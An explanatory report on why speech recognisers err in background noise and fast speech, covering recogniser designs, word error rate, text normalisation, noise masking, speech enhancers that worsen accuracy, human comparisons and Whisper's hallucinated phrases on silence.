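# How speech recognition fails in background noise and fast speech: misheard words, false hesitation markers and confused vocabulary

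## How does a speech recogniser work, and how are its errors counted?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, also called a speech recogniser, converts a recording or live microphone signal into text. People use it to caption video, dictate messages, draft notes of medical consultations and transcribe research interviews. The best recognisers now get about 98 words in 100 right on clear English speech, but they do worse with background noise, fast talkers or specialist subjects. They drop words, replace them with similar-sounding ones and add text that nobody spoke. They also leave out "um" and "uh", or insert them where the speaker never hesitated, and replace technical terms with everyday ones. Many of these errors result from the software's design.

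### From sound to tokens

For example, a doctor might dictate "the patient takes ten milligrams of hydroxyzine" in about three seconds. The recogniser cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each frequency band of each frame. This turns the sentence into about 300 columns of numbers. A neural network called the encoder converts them into a shorter sequence of features, each carrying information about its own slice of sound and the sound around it. The decoder then writes the text as tokens, which can be letters, whole words or, most often, pieces of words. A common word such as "takes" is usually one token, while "hydroxyzine" is likely to need several.

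The hard part is alignment, because the recogniser has hundreds of frames for seven words and nothing in the recording marks which frames belong to which word. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) sorts modern recognisers by how they handle alignment.

Frame-by-frame recognisers step through the audio in order. The simplest, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), gives every encoder position exactly one output, which is either a token or a special blank. The software then merges neighbouring repeats and deletes the blanks. In the survey's example, ten positions hold s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank, and the result is "see"; the blank between the two pairs of e's preserves the double letter. Many such paths spell the same text, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

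P(text | audio) = sum over all paths of P(a₁ | h₁) × P(a₂ | h₂) × … × P(a_T | h_T)

Here h₁ to h_T are the encoder's features and a₁ to a_T are the outputs along one path. No factor contains an earlier output, so the words already written have no direct influence on the next one. A transducer, the other frame-by-frame design, removes this restriction by adding a small network that takes the tokens written so far as input. At each position, a transducer can write several tokens or none before a blank moves it to the next position.

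Encoder-decoder recognisers write the transcript one token at a time instead of stepping through the audio frame by frame. The best-known is Whisper, released by OpenAI in 2022, which takes in up to 30 seconds of audio at a time. Its decoder chooses each token using the tokens it has already written and attention, a learned weighting over all the encoder's positions. Nothing in the design forces it to move steadily through the audio or to stop when the speech stops.

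Some recognisers use a large language model (LLM) as their decoder. Developers first train the LLM on huge amounts of text, so it can write fluent sentences even without audio.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ranks recognisers on a public leaderboard. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 86 of them as of March 2026. The table shows five of them, with their average word error rate (WER), which is roughly the share of words in error. It also shows how many hours of audio each transcribes in an hour of computing on the same chip.

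| Recogniser | Design | Average WER | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| OpenAI Whisper large v3 | encoder-decoder | 7.44% | 146 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | encoder-decoder | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | LLM | 5.52% | 280 |

These recognisers also differ in encoder, size and training data, so the rows don't compare design alone. But the full ranking shows the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. Encoder-decoder and LLM systems rank highest, with the best transducer tenth and the best CTC model 34th, but the frame-by-frame systems run many times faster. Some developers combine the two approaches. *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026) describes a Granite recogniser in which CTC produces a quick draft and the LLM checks it. At its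 fastest setting, the combination runs 4.4 times faster, with a WER 12% higher.

### The language prior

Every one of these designs weighs the sound against a language prior, a learned expectation of which words are likely whatever the audio contains. Older recognisers kept the two apart. They looked for the word sequence W that is most probable given the audio X, and Bayes' rule turns that search into a product:

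chosen words = the W that maximises P(X | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model supplies P(X | W), how well the sound fits the words. The language model supplies P(W), how likely the words are regardless of the sound. The remaining term in Bayes' rule, P(X), is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it.

Suppose a software engineer says "the parser failed". "Parser" sounds almost the same as "person", which is far more common in general text, so say the prior favours "person" 20 to 1. In a clear recording, the sound might fit "parser" 50 times better, which is enough to outweigh the prior, and the recogniser outputs the right word. If a fan is running beside the microphone, its noise blurs the consonants that separate the two words. The sound might then fit "parser" only about 5 times better, and "person" wins by 4 to 1. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how noise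 and rare vocabulary can combine to cause one error. Noise weakens the evidence from the sound, so the prior has more influence on the result.

Transducers, encoder-decoders and LLM recognisers fold both terms into a single network. In the encoder-decoder and LLM designs each token depends on the audio and on the tokens already written:

P(W | X) = P(w₁ | X) × P(w₂ | w₁, X) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, X) × …

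Once the decoder has written "ten milligrams of", drug names are probable even before it uses the sound of the next word. An early mistake also becomes part of the context for every later token.

CTC is the partial exception. *End-to-End Attention-based Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2015) notes that a CTC network lacks a language model and that adding one improves it greatly, and *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) treats CTC as a purely acoustic model. The difference is smaller with newer encoders. According to *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), attention inside the encoder lets frames use information from one another, which gives CTC some implicit language modelling too.

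A recogniser built as a single network has no separate P(W), the probability of the words without the audio. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by replacing the recording with silence and measuring the probability the model still assigns to a given stretch of text. The difference between this probability and the one with the real audio is the sound's contribution.

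### Counting the errors

To score a recogniser, an evaluator compares its output with a reference transcript, a text that a person has checked against the recording. A program lines the two up word by word with the fewest possible edits. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a study of dictation software, give the usual definitions. A substitution (S) is a wrong word, a deletion (D) a missing word and an insertion (I) an extra word. With N words in the reference transcript,

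WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose the doctor's sentence comes out as "um the patient takes milligrams of hydralazine".

| Reference | – | the | patient | takes | ten | milligrams | of | hydroxyzine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | um | the | patient | takes | – | milligrams | of | hydralazine |
| Error | insertion | | | | deletion | | | substitution |

That is three errors against seven reference words, so WER is 3/7, or 43%. If the evaluator strips fillers such as "um" before scoring, it is 2/7, or 29%.

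WER gives every error the same weight. An output whose only error is the stray "um" scores 1/7, and so does one whose only error is "hydralazine" in place of "hydroxyzine". Hydralazine is a blood-pressure drug, while hydroxyzine is an antihistamine (a later section covers confusable drug names). *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example: for the phrase "the metrics", the outputs "metrics" and "the mets" both score 50%, but only "metrics" keeps the meaning.

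*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values that software would have to act on, such as phone numbers, file paths and command options. Whisper large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a word error rate (WER) near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%.

WER also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose a dictation of eleven equally long sentences scores 9%. As Mansoor and colleagues point out, the recogniser may have got every eleventh word wrong, or it may have written ten sentences perfectly and lost the other one. In their tests on quiet English, a self-hosted Whisper and AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro scored 8.3% and 8.2%, but Whisper left out more words (2.2% against 1.3%) and the AssemblyAI model added more (4.0% against 2.9%). Omissions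 are harder for a reader to spot than additions, because a missing word often leaves no visible gap.

WER can exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors but do not lengthen the reference. If someone says "yes" and the recogniser outputs "thank you very much", the WER is 400%. Average WER also depends on how it is calculated. An evaluator can pool all the words from a set of recordings, or work out a WER for each recording and take the mean, which gives short, badly transcribed clips more influence. In the audit by Mei and colleagues, the mean over recordings was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than the pooled figure for the same transcripts.

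### What text normalisation does to a score

A recogniser that writes "25" where the reference has "twenty-five" has recognised the speech correctly. Evaluators normalise both texts before comparing them so that such differences don't count as errors. Most use some version of the rules that OpenAI published with Whisper. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial AI systems, describes its version in *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. It converts text to lower case, removes punctuation, expands contractions, standardises numbers and spelling, and deletes "uh" and "um".

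The Hugging Face leaderboard also deletes fillers, so neither ranking changes when a recogniser inserts an "um" that nobody said or leaves out a real one.

How much normalisation shifts a score depends on the speech, because speech with many false starts contains far more for the rules to remove. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven dictation systems, two of them also in a mode that tidies the text, on recordings of one person reading prepared messages. Applying Whisper's normalisation rules lowered every WER on quiet English by 1.0 to 3.8 points and hardly changed the order of the systems. Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage and often fills speech with repeats and broken-off words. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service with minimal cleaning, but significantly worse once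 the evaluators had removed fillers, fragments and repetitions from both the reference and the system transcripts.

The reference transcript involves a similar choice. A verbatim transcript keeps hesitations, repeats and false starts, and a clean one leaves them out. Mansoor and colleagues made both for their recordings, with the clean version giving the message the speaker meant to send. Measured against the clean version, Google's Gemini transcriber had an error rate of 6.9% in its default mode and 3.9% in its tidying mode. Against the verbatim version, the rates were 3.7% and 4.6%. The second difference is small enough to be chance, but changing only the reference removed the tidying mode's clear lead.

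### Mishearing and hallucination

A mishearing is a wrong word that sounds like what the speaker said, such as "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine". A hallucination is output that corresponds to no speech, as when the doctor stops talking and the transcript continues with "thank you". The two errors have different causes and remedies. A reader who says a misheard word aloud may also be able to guess the right one.

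*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) turned the distinction into a rule for human annotators. It defines a hallucination as output with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio, which the annotators judged by listening, without relying on the reference transcript. Two people marked each of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls, as transcribed by seven recognisers, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.87), so people can draw the distinction consistently.

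WER does not show whether an output contains hallucinations. Outputs with and without them overlapped heavily in score, and hallucinations occurred in outputs with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one error in sixteen words. Counting insertions alone does not identify them either. An extra "um" counts as one insertion whether the speaker said it and a clean reference transcript omits it, the recogniser mistook a breath for a syllable, or the recogniser invented it.

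### Accuracy on clean English in late 2026

"Clean" speech is speech with little other sound behind it. Engineers express this as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. At −5 dB the noise is about three times as powerful as the speech.

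Recognisers make few errors on clean recordings. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) compares seven recognisers on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and finds WERs between 1.15% and 1.96% on the clean portion and between 2.38% and 4.35% on the harder one. In late 2026, an Alibaba model ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* at 1.7%, with several others at about 2%, on a mixture of requests to voice assistants, parliamentary speeches and earnings calls. A model's score can also vary with the company running it. On the same leaderboard, Whisper large v3 gets 4.1%, 4.5% or 10.1% depending on the provider.

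The best average on the Hugging Face leaderboard in March was much higher, at 5.42%. Its test sets include recordings of meetings, and some of its reference transcripts contain mistakes. Lebryk and colleagues found probable errors in about 3% of the reference words in one of those sets, VoxPopuli, which consists of speeches in the European Parliament. A flawless recogniser would therefore score roughly 3% on that set.

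When a test set's reference transcripts contain mistakes, a recogniser can score better than it should by repeating them, and some do. In one parliamentary clip the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference lacks the "Thank you". Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that six of eleven open recognisers also left it out. When a synthetic voice with no link to the parliament spoke the same sentence, all eleven included the words. The researchers also silenced spoken numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, and some of the strongest models still wrote the correct number in roughly 30 to 40% of cases. Guessing from context explains part of this, but the rate fell for several models on new recordings of the same type, which suggests that familiarity with the test material also contributed.

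Evaluators have responded by testing on recordings that developers cannot obtain. In May 2026 the Hugging Face leaderboard added private sets of read and conversational English, but its default average still excludes them (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). Half of the Artificial Analysis score comes from unpublished recordings and half from public ones with corrected transcripts. Its figure of about 2% is therefore a better guide to clear English speech than the lowest LibriSpeech results.

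## What does background noise do to spoken words?

Noise adds energy to the frequency bands that a recogniser measures. Where the noise is stronger than the speech, it hides most of the speech signal, an effect called masking. Vowels are fairly resistant because they are loud and carry most of their energy at low frequencies. Consonants such as "s", "f" and "t" are much weaker and rely on high frequencies, so noise masks them first.

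The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) hides how much more noise affects quiet consonants than vowels, because it averages over the whole recording and vowels supply most of the speech power. Suppose a speaker's vowels have 100 times the power of the "f" sounds, a gap of 20 dB. In a recording with an SNR of 10 dB, the vowels then have about ten times the power of the noise, while each "f" has about a tenth of it. The recording would sound fairly clear to a listener, even though the "f" sounds are almost gone. The type of noise also matters, because a low hum doesn't cover the high frequencies of these consonants, but white noise does, since its power is spread evenly over all frequencies.

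### Which sounds go first

Bleeck (2025), in *The Simulated Phoneme Speech Test (SimPhon Speech Test)*, counted these losses for each phone (a single speech sound). Bleeck was designing a hearing test and used the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 in place of human listeners. A synthetic voice read single words, and software added noise. In some runs, the software also weakened the high frequencies to imitate hearing loss.

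In noise alone, the recogniser most often wrote "f" for "s", "d" for "t", "t" for "d", "t" for "ch" and "p" for "b". Noise would be expected to merge these pairs. For example, "s" and "f" are both hisses that differ mainly in their high frequencies, and "t" differs from "d" largely by a short puff of air. "Sealing" can therefore become "feeling", and "chop" can become "top". The recogniser most often dropped the short vowels in "cut" and "bit", along with "n", "s" and "k". It added phones less often than it dropped or swapped them. When the high frequencies were also weakened, the average distance between the spoken word and the output rose from 3.08 to 3.90 phones.

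Bleeck names the use of a recogniser instead of people as the study's main limitation. That is a serious gap for a hearing test, but it matters less here because this report is about recogniser errors. Two other features of the design matter more. Bleeck chose words that were easy to confuse, so the results show which swaps happen but not how often they happen in ordinary speech. Bleeck also presented the words one at a time. In a sentence, the recogniser's language prior would correct some of these errors and cause others, since "feeling" is a much more common word than "sealing".

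Short, unstressed words are also vulnerable. *Evaluating Open-Source ASR Systems* (Imai, Chowdhury and Stent, 2025) tested six open recognisers on 400 turns from each of six collections of real speech. On noisy dinner-party conversations, the average WER was 106%, and it fell to 96% when the researchers left very common words such as "the" and "of" out of the scoring. On company earnings calls, leaving them out raised the WER from 17% to 21%. Common words therefore caused more than their usual share of the errors at the dinner parties. Noise may not be the only reason, because dinner guests also talk over one another. The researchers found no significant link between a clip's measured noise level and its WER, which they attributed to the narrow range of noise levels in their recordings.

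### Why babble is worse than other noise

Babble, the sound of several people talking at once, occupies the same frequencies as the speech it covers and contains real pieces of words. *Development and validation of a sentence-in-noise test for signal-to-noise ratio loss*, which describes a South African hearing test, explains that babble from four talkers adds linguistic interference to ordinary masking. A human listener has to work out which sounds belong to the person they are following. A recogniser with one microphone faces a similar problem, and usually has only loudness and continuity to identify the right voice.

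*Whisper-Flamingo* (2024), which added video of the speaker's lips to Whisper, tested several kinds of noise at several levels. Babble made recognition harder than music or natural sounds did. When the noise was at least as powerful as the speech, babble was also harder than a single competing voice. Multilingual babble was the hardest of the three kinds of babble tested, but two of the three each came from a single noise file, so the order among them could be due to the particular recordings.

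### Eleven dictation systems in a noisy room

In a November 2026 dictation study, Mansoor and colleagues tested how babble affects two open models, which they ran themselves, and nine commercial services. Their software sent each clip at the speed of speech, as a microphone would, and opened a new session for every clip. They counted only text that a system had committed to. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser.

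Mansoor and colleagues' own English recordings contain 73 messages read in a quiet room, 17 read with a fan running and 16 whispered. The reader read different messages in each condition, so the recordings don't isolate the effect of the fan noise. All the systems, including the two with a tidying mode, scored better with the fan on than in the quiet room; Gemini's WER was 2.5% with the fan and 6.9% without it. The fan messages were probably easier, and the accent differed as well, since a classifier labelled 16 of the 17 fan messages as mostly South Asian English, against 9 of the 73 quiet ones. Mansoor and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two sets.

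The real-noise test used VOiCES, a public collection made by playing audiobook sentences through a loudspeaker in a room and recording them again. It took 100 sentences from 100 speakers, half of them women, in four versions: the clean original, a recording from a distant microphone in a quiet room, one with babble and one with a television playing. The words are the same in all four versions, so any difference in word error rate (WER) comes from the recording conditions. The table gives the WER for each version, and the last column shows how much of the babble WER comes from missing words.

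| System | Clean | Distant microphone | With babble | With television | Words missing in babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3% | 7.7% | 38.7% | 10.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.3% | 10.5% | 50.9% | 16.3% | 21.9% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 2.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 12.4% | 27.2% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 2.3% | 4.8% | 59.6% | 13.2% | 45.5% |
| Whisper large v3, self-hosted | 2.1% | 4.2% | 62.5% | 17.7% | 41.6% |
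| Whisper large v3 behind a speech detector | 2.1% | 11.9% | 63.4% | 23.4% | 34.2% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 66.6% | 19.4% | 25.7% |
| ElevenLabs, tidying mode | 2.7% | 4.6% | 66.9% | 18.8% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, tidying mode | 4.6% | 5.3% | 71.2% | 23.0% | 45.4% |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 2.4% | 6.5% | 77.5% | 25.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.5% | 5.1% | 81.7% | 24.8% | 76.3% |
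| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2% | 8.0% | 85.1% | 29.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 3.0% | 8.8% | 93.6% | 41.2% | 91.6% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3% | 10.1% | 94.9% | 50.4% | 93.5% |

Using a distant microphone in a quiet room raised word error rate (WER) by 1 to 10 percentage points, and adding babble raised it by another 31 to 85. WER on clean audio was between 2.1% and 4.6% for every system and did not predict which systems would do well in the harder conditions. Zoom did worse than average with the distant microphone in a quiet room, but best with babble and with television. Television raised Zoom's WER by 2.6 points, which is small enough to be chance, and Deepgram's by 40.

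Missing words are the largest part of the babble errors in eleven of the fourteen rows. Deepgram and GPT-Realtime-Whisper left out more than nine words in ten, so a user would notice that almost all the text was missing. The ElevenLabs system left out about a quarter of the words and got another third wrong, which is harder to spot. Outsiders cannot tell whether a hosted service's recogniser missed the words or an earlier step discarded the audio (the next section covers detectors that drop audio).

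Gemini's figure is not directly comparable with the others because Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds on 67 of the 100 babble clips, and the researchers scored those as empty transcripts. On the other 33 clips its WER was 40.3%, close to Zoom's, though those may have been the easier clips. In tidying mode it returned nothing on 12 clips.

Extra words never exceeded 7.3%, and Mansoor and colleagues conclude that no system was transcribing the background talk. This is convincing for the systems that wrote very little, but less certain for ElevenLabs, because a word picked up from the babble counts as a substitution rather than an extra word if it replaces a word in the sentence.

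A second run of GPT-Live-Transcribe on the same clips gave 3.5%, 8.0%, 84.5% and 29.4%, within about half a point of the first. With the system's delay setting at its minimum, the figures were 4.7%, 12.3%, 85.8% and 35.8%, so accuracy was worse at a distance and with the television, while babble was nearly as bad either way. The test covers one room, one microphone position and one kind of read speech, and other rooms or louder or softer babble would give different numbers. The ranking also gives little evidence about the effect of steady noise from a fan or a car.

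### Removing the noise first

Speech enhancers are programs that remove noise from speech. Phones and laptops often apply one by default before the sound reaches a recogniser. In *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues tested whether this helps with medical dictation. They work for EkaCare, an Indian company that sells software for writing up consultations.

EkaCare employees acted out 500 consultations, mostly in English, and professionals transcribed them. The researchers then added continuous hospital sound (ventilation, equipment hum, distant talk) or short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, each at SNRs of 10, 30 and 50 dB, or white noise at three strengths. Four recognisers transcribed the original and noisy recordings before and after processing by an enhancer called MetricGAN+. This gave ten conditions for each recogniser and 40 comparisons in all.

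Enhancing the audio raised the word error rate (WER) in all 40 comparisons, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The table shows the WER before and after enhancement at the strongest level of each noise. The WER here treats "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same.

| Recogniser | Hospital sound, 10 dB | Short bursts, 10 dB | White noise, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large v3 | 8.82% → 25.83% | 8.0% → 17.68% | 16.19% → 51.11% |
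| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 10.86% → 16.79% | 10.05% → 13.29% | 15.58% → 27.48% |
| Google Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.34% → 12.32% | 6.42% → 9.52% | 11.2% → 57.77% |
| Parrotlet-a (EkaCare) | 4.22% → 9.24% | 3.49% → 6.88% | 7.69% → 22.46% |

Whisper's WER on the original recordings was about 6.5%, so hospital sound at 10 dB raised it by a little over two points. Removing that sound with the enhancer raised it by another 17. Even on the original recordings, where there was nothing to remove, the enhancer raised the four recognisers' WER by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

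The enhancer's design may explain this. MetricGAN+ splits the recording into short frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. A neural network then estimates a factor for each measurement, near zero where it detects noise and near one where it detects speech. The software multiplies each measurement by its factor and rebuilds the sound. A faint "s" inside a hiss resembles the hiss, so the network may remove both. Its developers also trained it to raise scores for how good speech sounds to people, and a smooth voice with a few consonants missing can score well.

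Chondhekar and colleagues offer two explanations, which can both be true. Large recognisers learn from huge amounts of real-world audio, much of it noisy, so they may already be able to use faint cues that the enhancer deletes. Enhancers also add distortions, such as smeared frequencies and abrupt jumps, that rarely occur in the training recordings. The study did not test one explanation against the other. The harm on the original recordings shows only that the damage can occur without noise.

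### Does this hold for other enhancers?

All 40 comparisons gave the same result, but they share one enhancer and one set of 500 recordings, so they are far from 40 independent tests. Four of the nine noisy conditions have an SNR of 30 or 50 dB, where there is hardly any noise to remove (at 50 dB the speech has 100,000 times the power of the noise). The researchers also mixed the noise in by computer, without the echo of a real room. They list the single enhancer and the artificial noise among their limitations and do not claim that enhancement always harms recognition.

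In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) tested five other enhancers with seven recognisers on 30 recordings of read English, at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. They also had 20 people transcribe the same material. The table gives the percentage of words right (100% minus the WER) for the people and five of the recognisers.

| Listener | Clean | Noisy | After enhancement (worst to best of five) |
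|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 69.0–81.2% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 73.4–89.8% |
| Whisper large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 77.9–91.4% |
| Whisper base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 64.4–83.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 68.5–81.1% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 59.7–72.7% |

Parakeet, the Whisper models and the human listeners all did worse with every enhancer. QuartzNet, a small older recogniser, improved with all five, and wav2vec 2.0 improved with four. This fits the idea that enhancement helps models trained on little noisy speech. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the newer models do worse because their training data included noisy speech but not the distortions that enhancement leaves behind.

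Like MetricGAN+, however, these enhancers were all trained on VoiceBank, a standard collection of clean speech, with noise mixed in. An enhancer may fail simply because the noise it meets in use is unlike the noise it was trained on. In *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an enhancer on the same collection. On held-out recordings from that collection, it lowered Whisper's WER from 3.12% to 2.34%. On real recordings from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and street junctions, it raised Whisper's WER from 6.48% to 15.75%, though it still lowered wav2vec 2.0's from 42.24% to 30.91%.

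Li and colleagues also tried a repair that requires no further training. They mix some of the noisy recording back into the enhanced one:

blend = s × noisy + (1 − s) × enhanced

The weight s comes from the recogniser's own confidence in each version, c:

s = c(noisy) ÷ (c(noisy) + c(enhanced))

If the recogniser's confidence is 0.9 on the noisy version and 0.6 on the enhanced one, s is 0.6 and the blend is 60% noisy. The original sound then partly restores what the enhancer removed. On the real street and café recordings, the blend brought Whisper's WER down to 5.86%, slightly better than leaving the audio alone. With a weaker enhancer, the WER was 6.60%, a little worse than with the untouched recordings. Blending also requires running the recogniser three times instead of once.

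Enhancers can do better when researchers design or choose them with recognition in mind. In *Robust Speech Recognition with Schrödinger Bridge-Based Speech Enhancement* (Nasretdinov, Korostik and Jukić, 2025), a generative enhancer cut WER by about 40% relative to unprocessed audio on recordings with both noise and echo. A generative enhancer produces new clean-sounding speech instead of only turning down parts of the recording. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) feeds Whisper's provisional text predictions back into the enhancer while it works, which consistently lowered WER compared with enhancing the sound alone. That test used Whisper base, one of the smaller models, so it doesn't show how much a large one would gain.

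*Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a similar split. Placing an ordinary enhancer before standard recognisers helped only in some cases. Enhancement consistently helped a recogniser that takes discrete sound codes as input, and the best results in noise came from a network that predicted clean codes directly from the noisy recording.

Speech enhancement can help or hurt recognition of the same speech, depending on the enhancer. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) compared enhancers on five collections of speech recorded inside noisy MRI scanners, using three recognisers. The recordings had already been through conventional noise reduction. One enhancer lowered word error rate (WER) in 11 of 15 comparisons, by 1.28 points on average, while another raised it in 13 of 15, by 3.04 points. Predicted sound quality scores did not reliably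 indicate which recordings a recogniser would transcribe well.

The medical result therefore suggests that the unprocessed recording is usually the better input when the recogniser is large and modern and the enhancer is general-purpose. It does not support a rule against all noise removal. Anyone who wants to use an enhancer should transcribe a sample of their own recordings with and without it, and keep the originals. A device that suppresses noise automatically may leave no unprocessed recording, so its settings are worth checking beforehand.

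### People and recognisers in the same noise

In the 1990s recognisers made far more errors than people did, even on quiet speech, but the best ones no longer do in English. In the test by de Oliveira and colleagues, people got 14.4% of the words wrong in noise, while Parakeet got 5.0% wrong and Whisper large v3 Turbo 5.9%. However, typing out an 11-second clip of loosely related sentences also tests memory and patience, and the listeners got 4.9% of the words wrong even on clean recordings. They could pause and replay the clips, which should have reduced that disadvantage.

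*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British English listeners with wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of Whisper in two kinds of noise, a steady hiss with the frequency profile of speech and the sound of a pub. According to the summary in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026), the large Whisper model beat the listeners in most conditions but only equalled them in pub noise. Human listeners seem to keep up best in real places where other people are talking.

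Aldholmi ran a similar comparison in Arabic, for which developers have less training data. The noise was the sound of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners were 20 sighted students with normal hearing, 10 blind men with normal hearing and 10 people with hearing loss who took off their hearing aids. All could replay each sentence as often as they liked before repeating it. The table shows the WER.

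| Listener | 10 dB | 5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Sighted listeners | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| Whisper | 6% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| TurboScribe, a commercial service | 8% | 18% | 35% | 50% |
| Listeners with hearing loss | 20% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

The gap between the sighted listeners and the two recognisers was not statistically significant. The blind listeners, however, recovered 85% of the words at −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The recording therefore still contained enough information to identify words that Whisper missed. With ten blind listeners, the exact figure is uncertain, but it is 30 points above Whisper's. Nobody tested human listeners on the 100 babble clips in the dictation study, so it is unknown how much of that speech a person could have followed.

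People and speech recognisers also make different kinds of errors. In Aldholmi's study, sighted listeners left out 19% of the words and added 6%, while Whisper left out 7% and added 19%. The University of Zurich reports that in Patman and Chodroff's test, people who could not make out a sentence tended to write down fragments. Under the worst conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. Whisper usually wrote complete, grammatical sentences but was more likely to fill the gaps with completely wrong information.

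The language prior would explain this difference. Wav2vec 2.0 uses CTC and has only a weak one, while Whisper's decoder can keep writing sentences from very weak evidence. In the tests by de Oliveira and colleagues, the Whisper models left out the fewest words of all the recognisers but added the most at low SNRs. Sometimes they repeated a phrase many times, and in the worst case the output contained more than 21 errors for every word spoken. But OpenAI's streaming version of Whisper left out nine words in ten when Mansoor and colleagues tested it with babble.

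## Why do recognisers write words when nobody is speaking?

When a recording contains no speech, Whisper's decoder has almost nothing to rely on except its language prior, and it often writes something anyway. In examples from *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026), Whisper transcribed a jackhammer as "thank you", a rooster as "i'm the best" and a car horn as "the train is coming up".

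### From silence to a sentence

For two candidate transcripts of the same audio, W₁ and W₂, Bayes' rule gives

P(W₁ | X) ÷ P(W₂ | X) = [P(X | W₁) ÷ P(X | W₂)] × [P(W₁) ÷ P(W₂)]

In clear speech the first bracket can be very large, because the right words fit the sound far better than any others. In silence no sentence fits better than another, so the first bracket is close to 1 and the second, which comes from the language prior, determines the transcript. If "thank you" were 1,000 times as common as "hydroxyzine" in the training text, it would be about 1,000 times as likely to appear in a transcript of silence. Whisper behaves as the formula describes but doesn't actually calculate it.

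The decoder can also produce an empty transcript, which is the correct answer, by writing its end-of-text marker straight away. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that Whisper is bad at this because its training taught it to write fluent text. As a safeguard, Whisper has a special "no speech" token, and by default the software discards the output when this token's probability is above 0.6. But as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out, the decoder that writes the text also supplies this probability, so the safeguard can fail for the same reason as the transcript.

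A recogniser based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles silence more easily, because it can output a blank for every stretch of audio. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran two recognisers on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city noise. Whisper large v3 produced output for 99.97% of the clips, while Conformer-CTC-Large, a CTC model, did so for 13.52%.

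The phrases Whisper writes when nobody is speaking probably come from its training data. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with loosely checked transcripts, and many of the invented phrases are typical of video subtitles. Subtitles often show a line such as "thanks for watching" or a credit to the subtitler during closing music, and a network trained on enough of these examples will learn to associate music or silence with such lines. The evidence is indirect, but some phrases, such as "subtitles by the amara org community", are hard to explain any other way.

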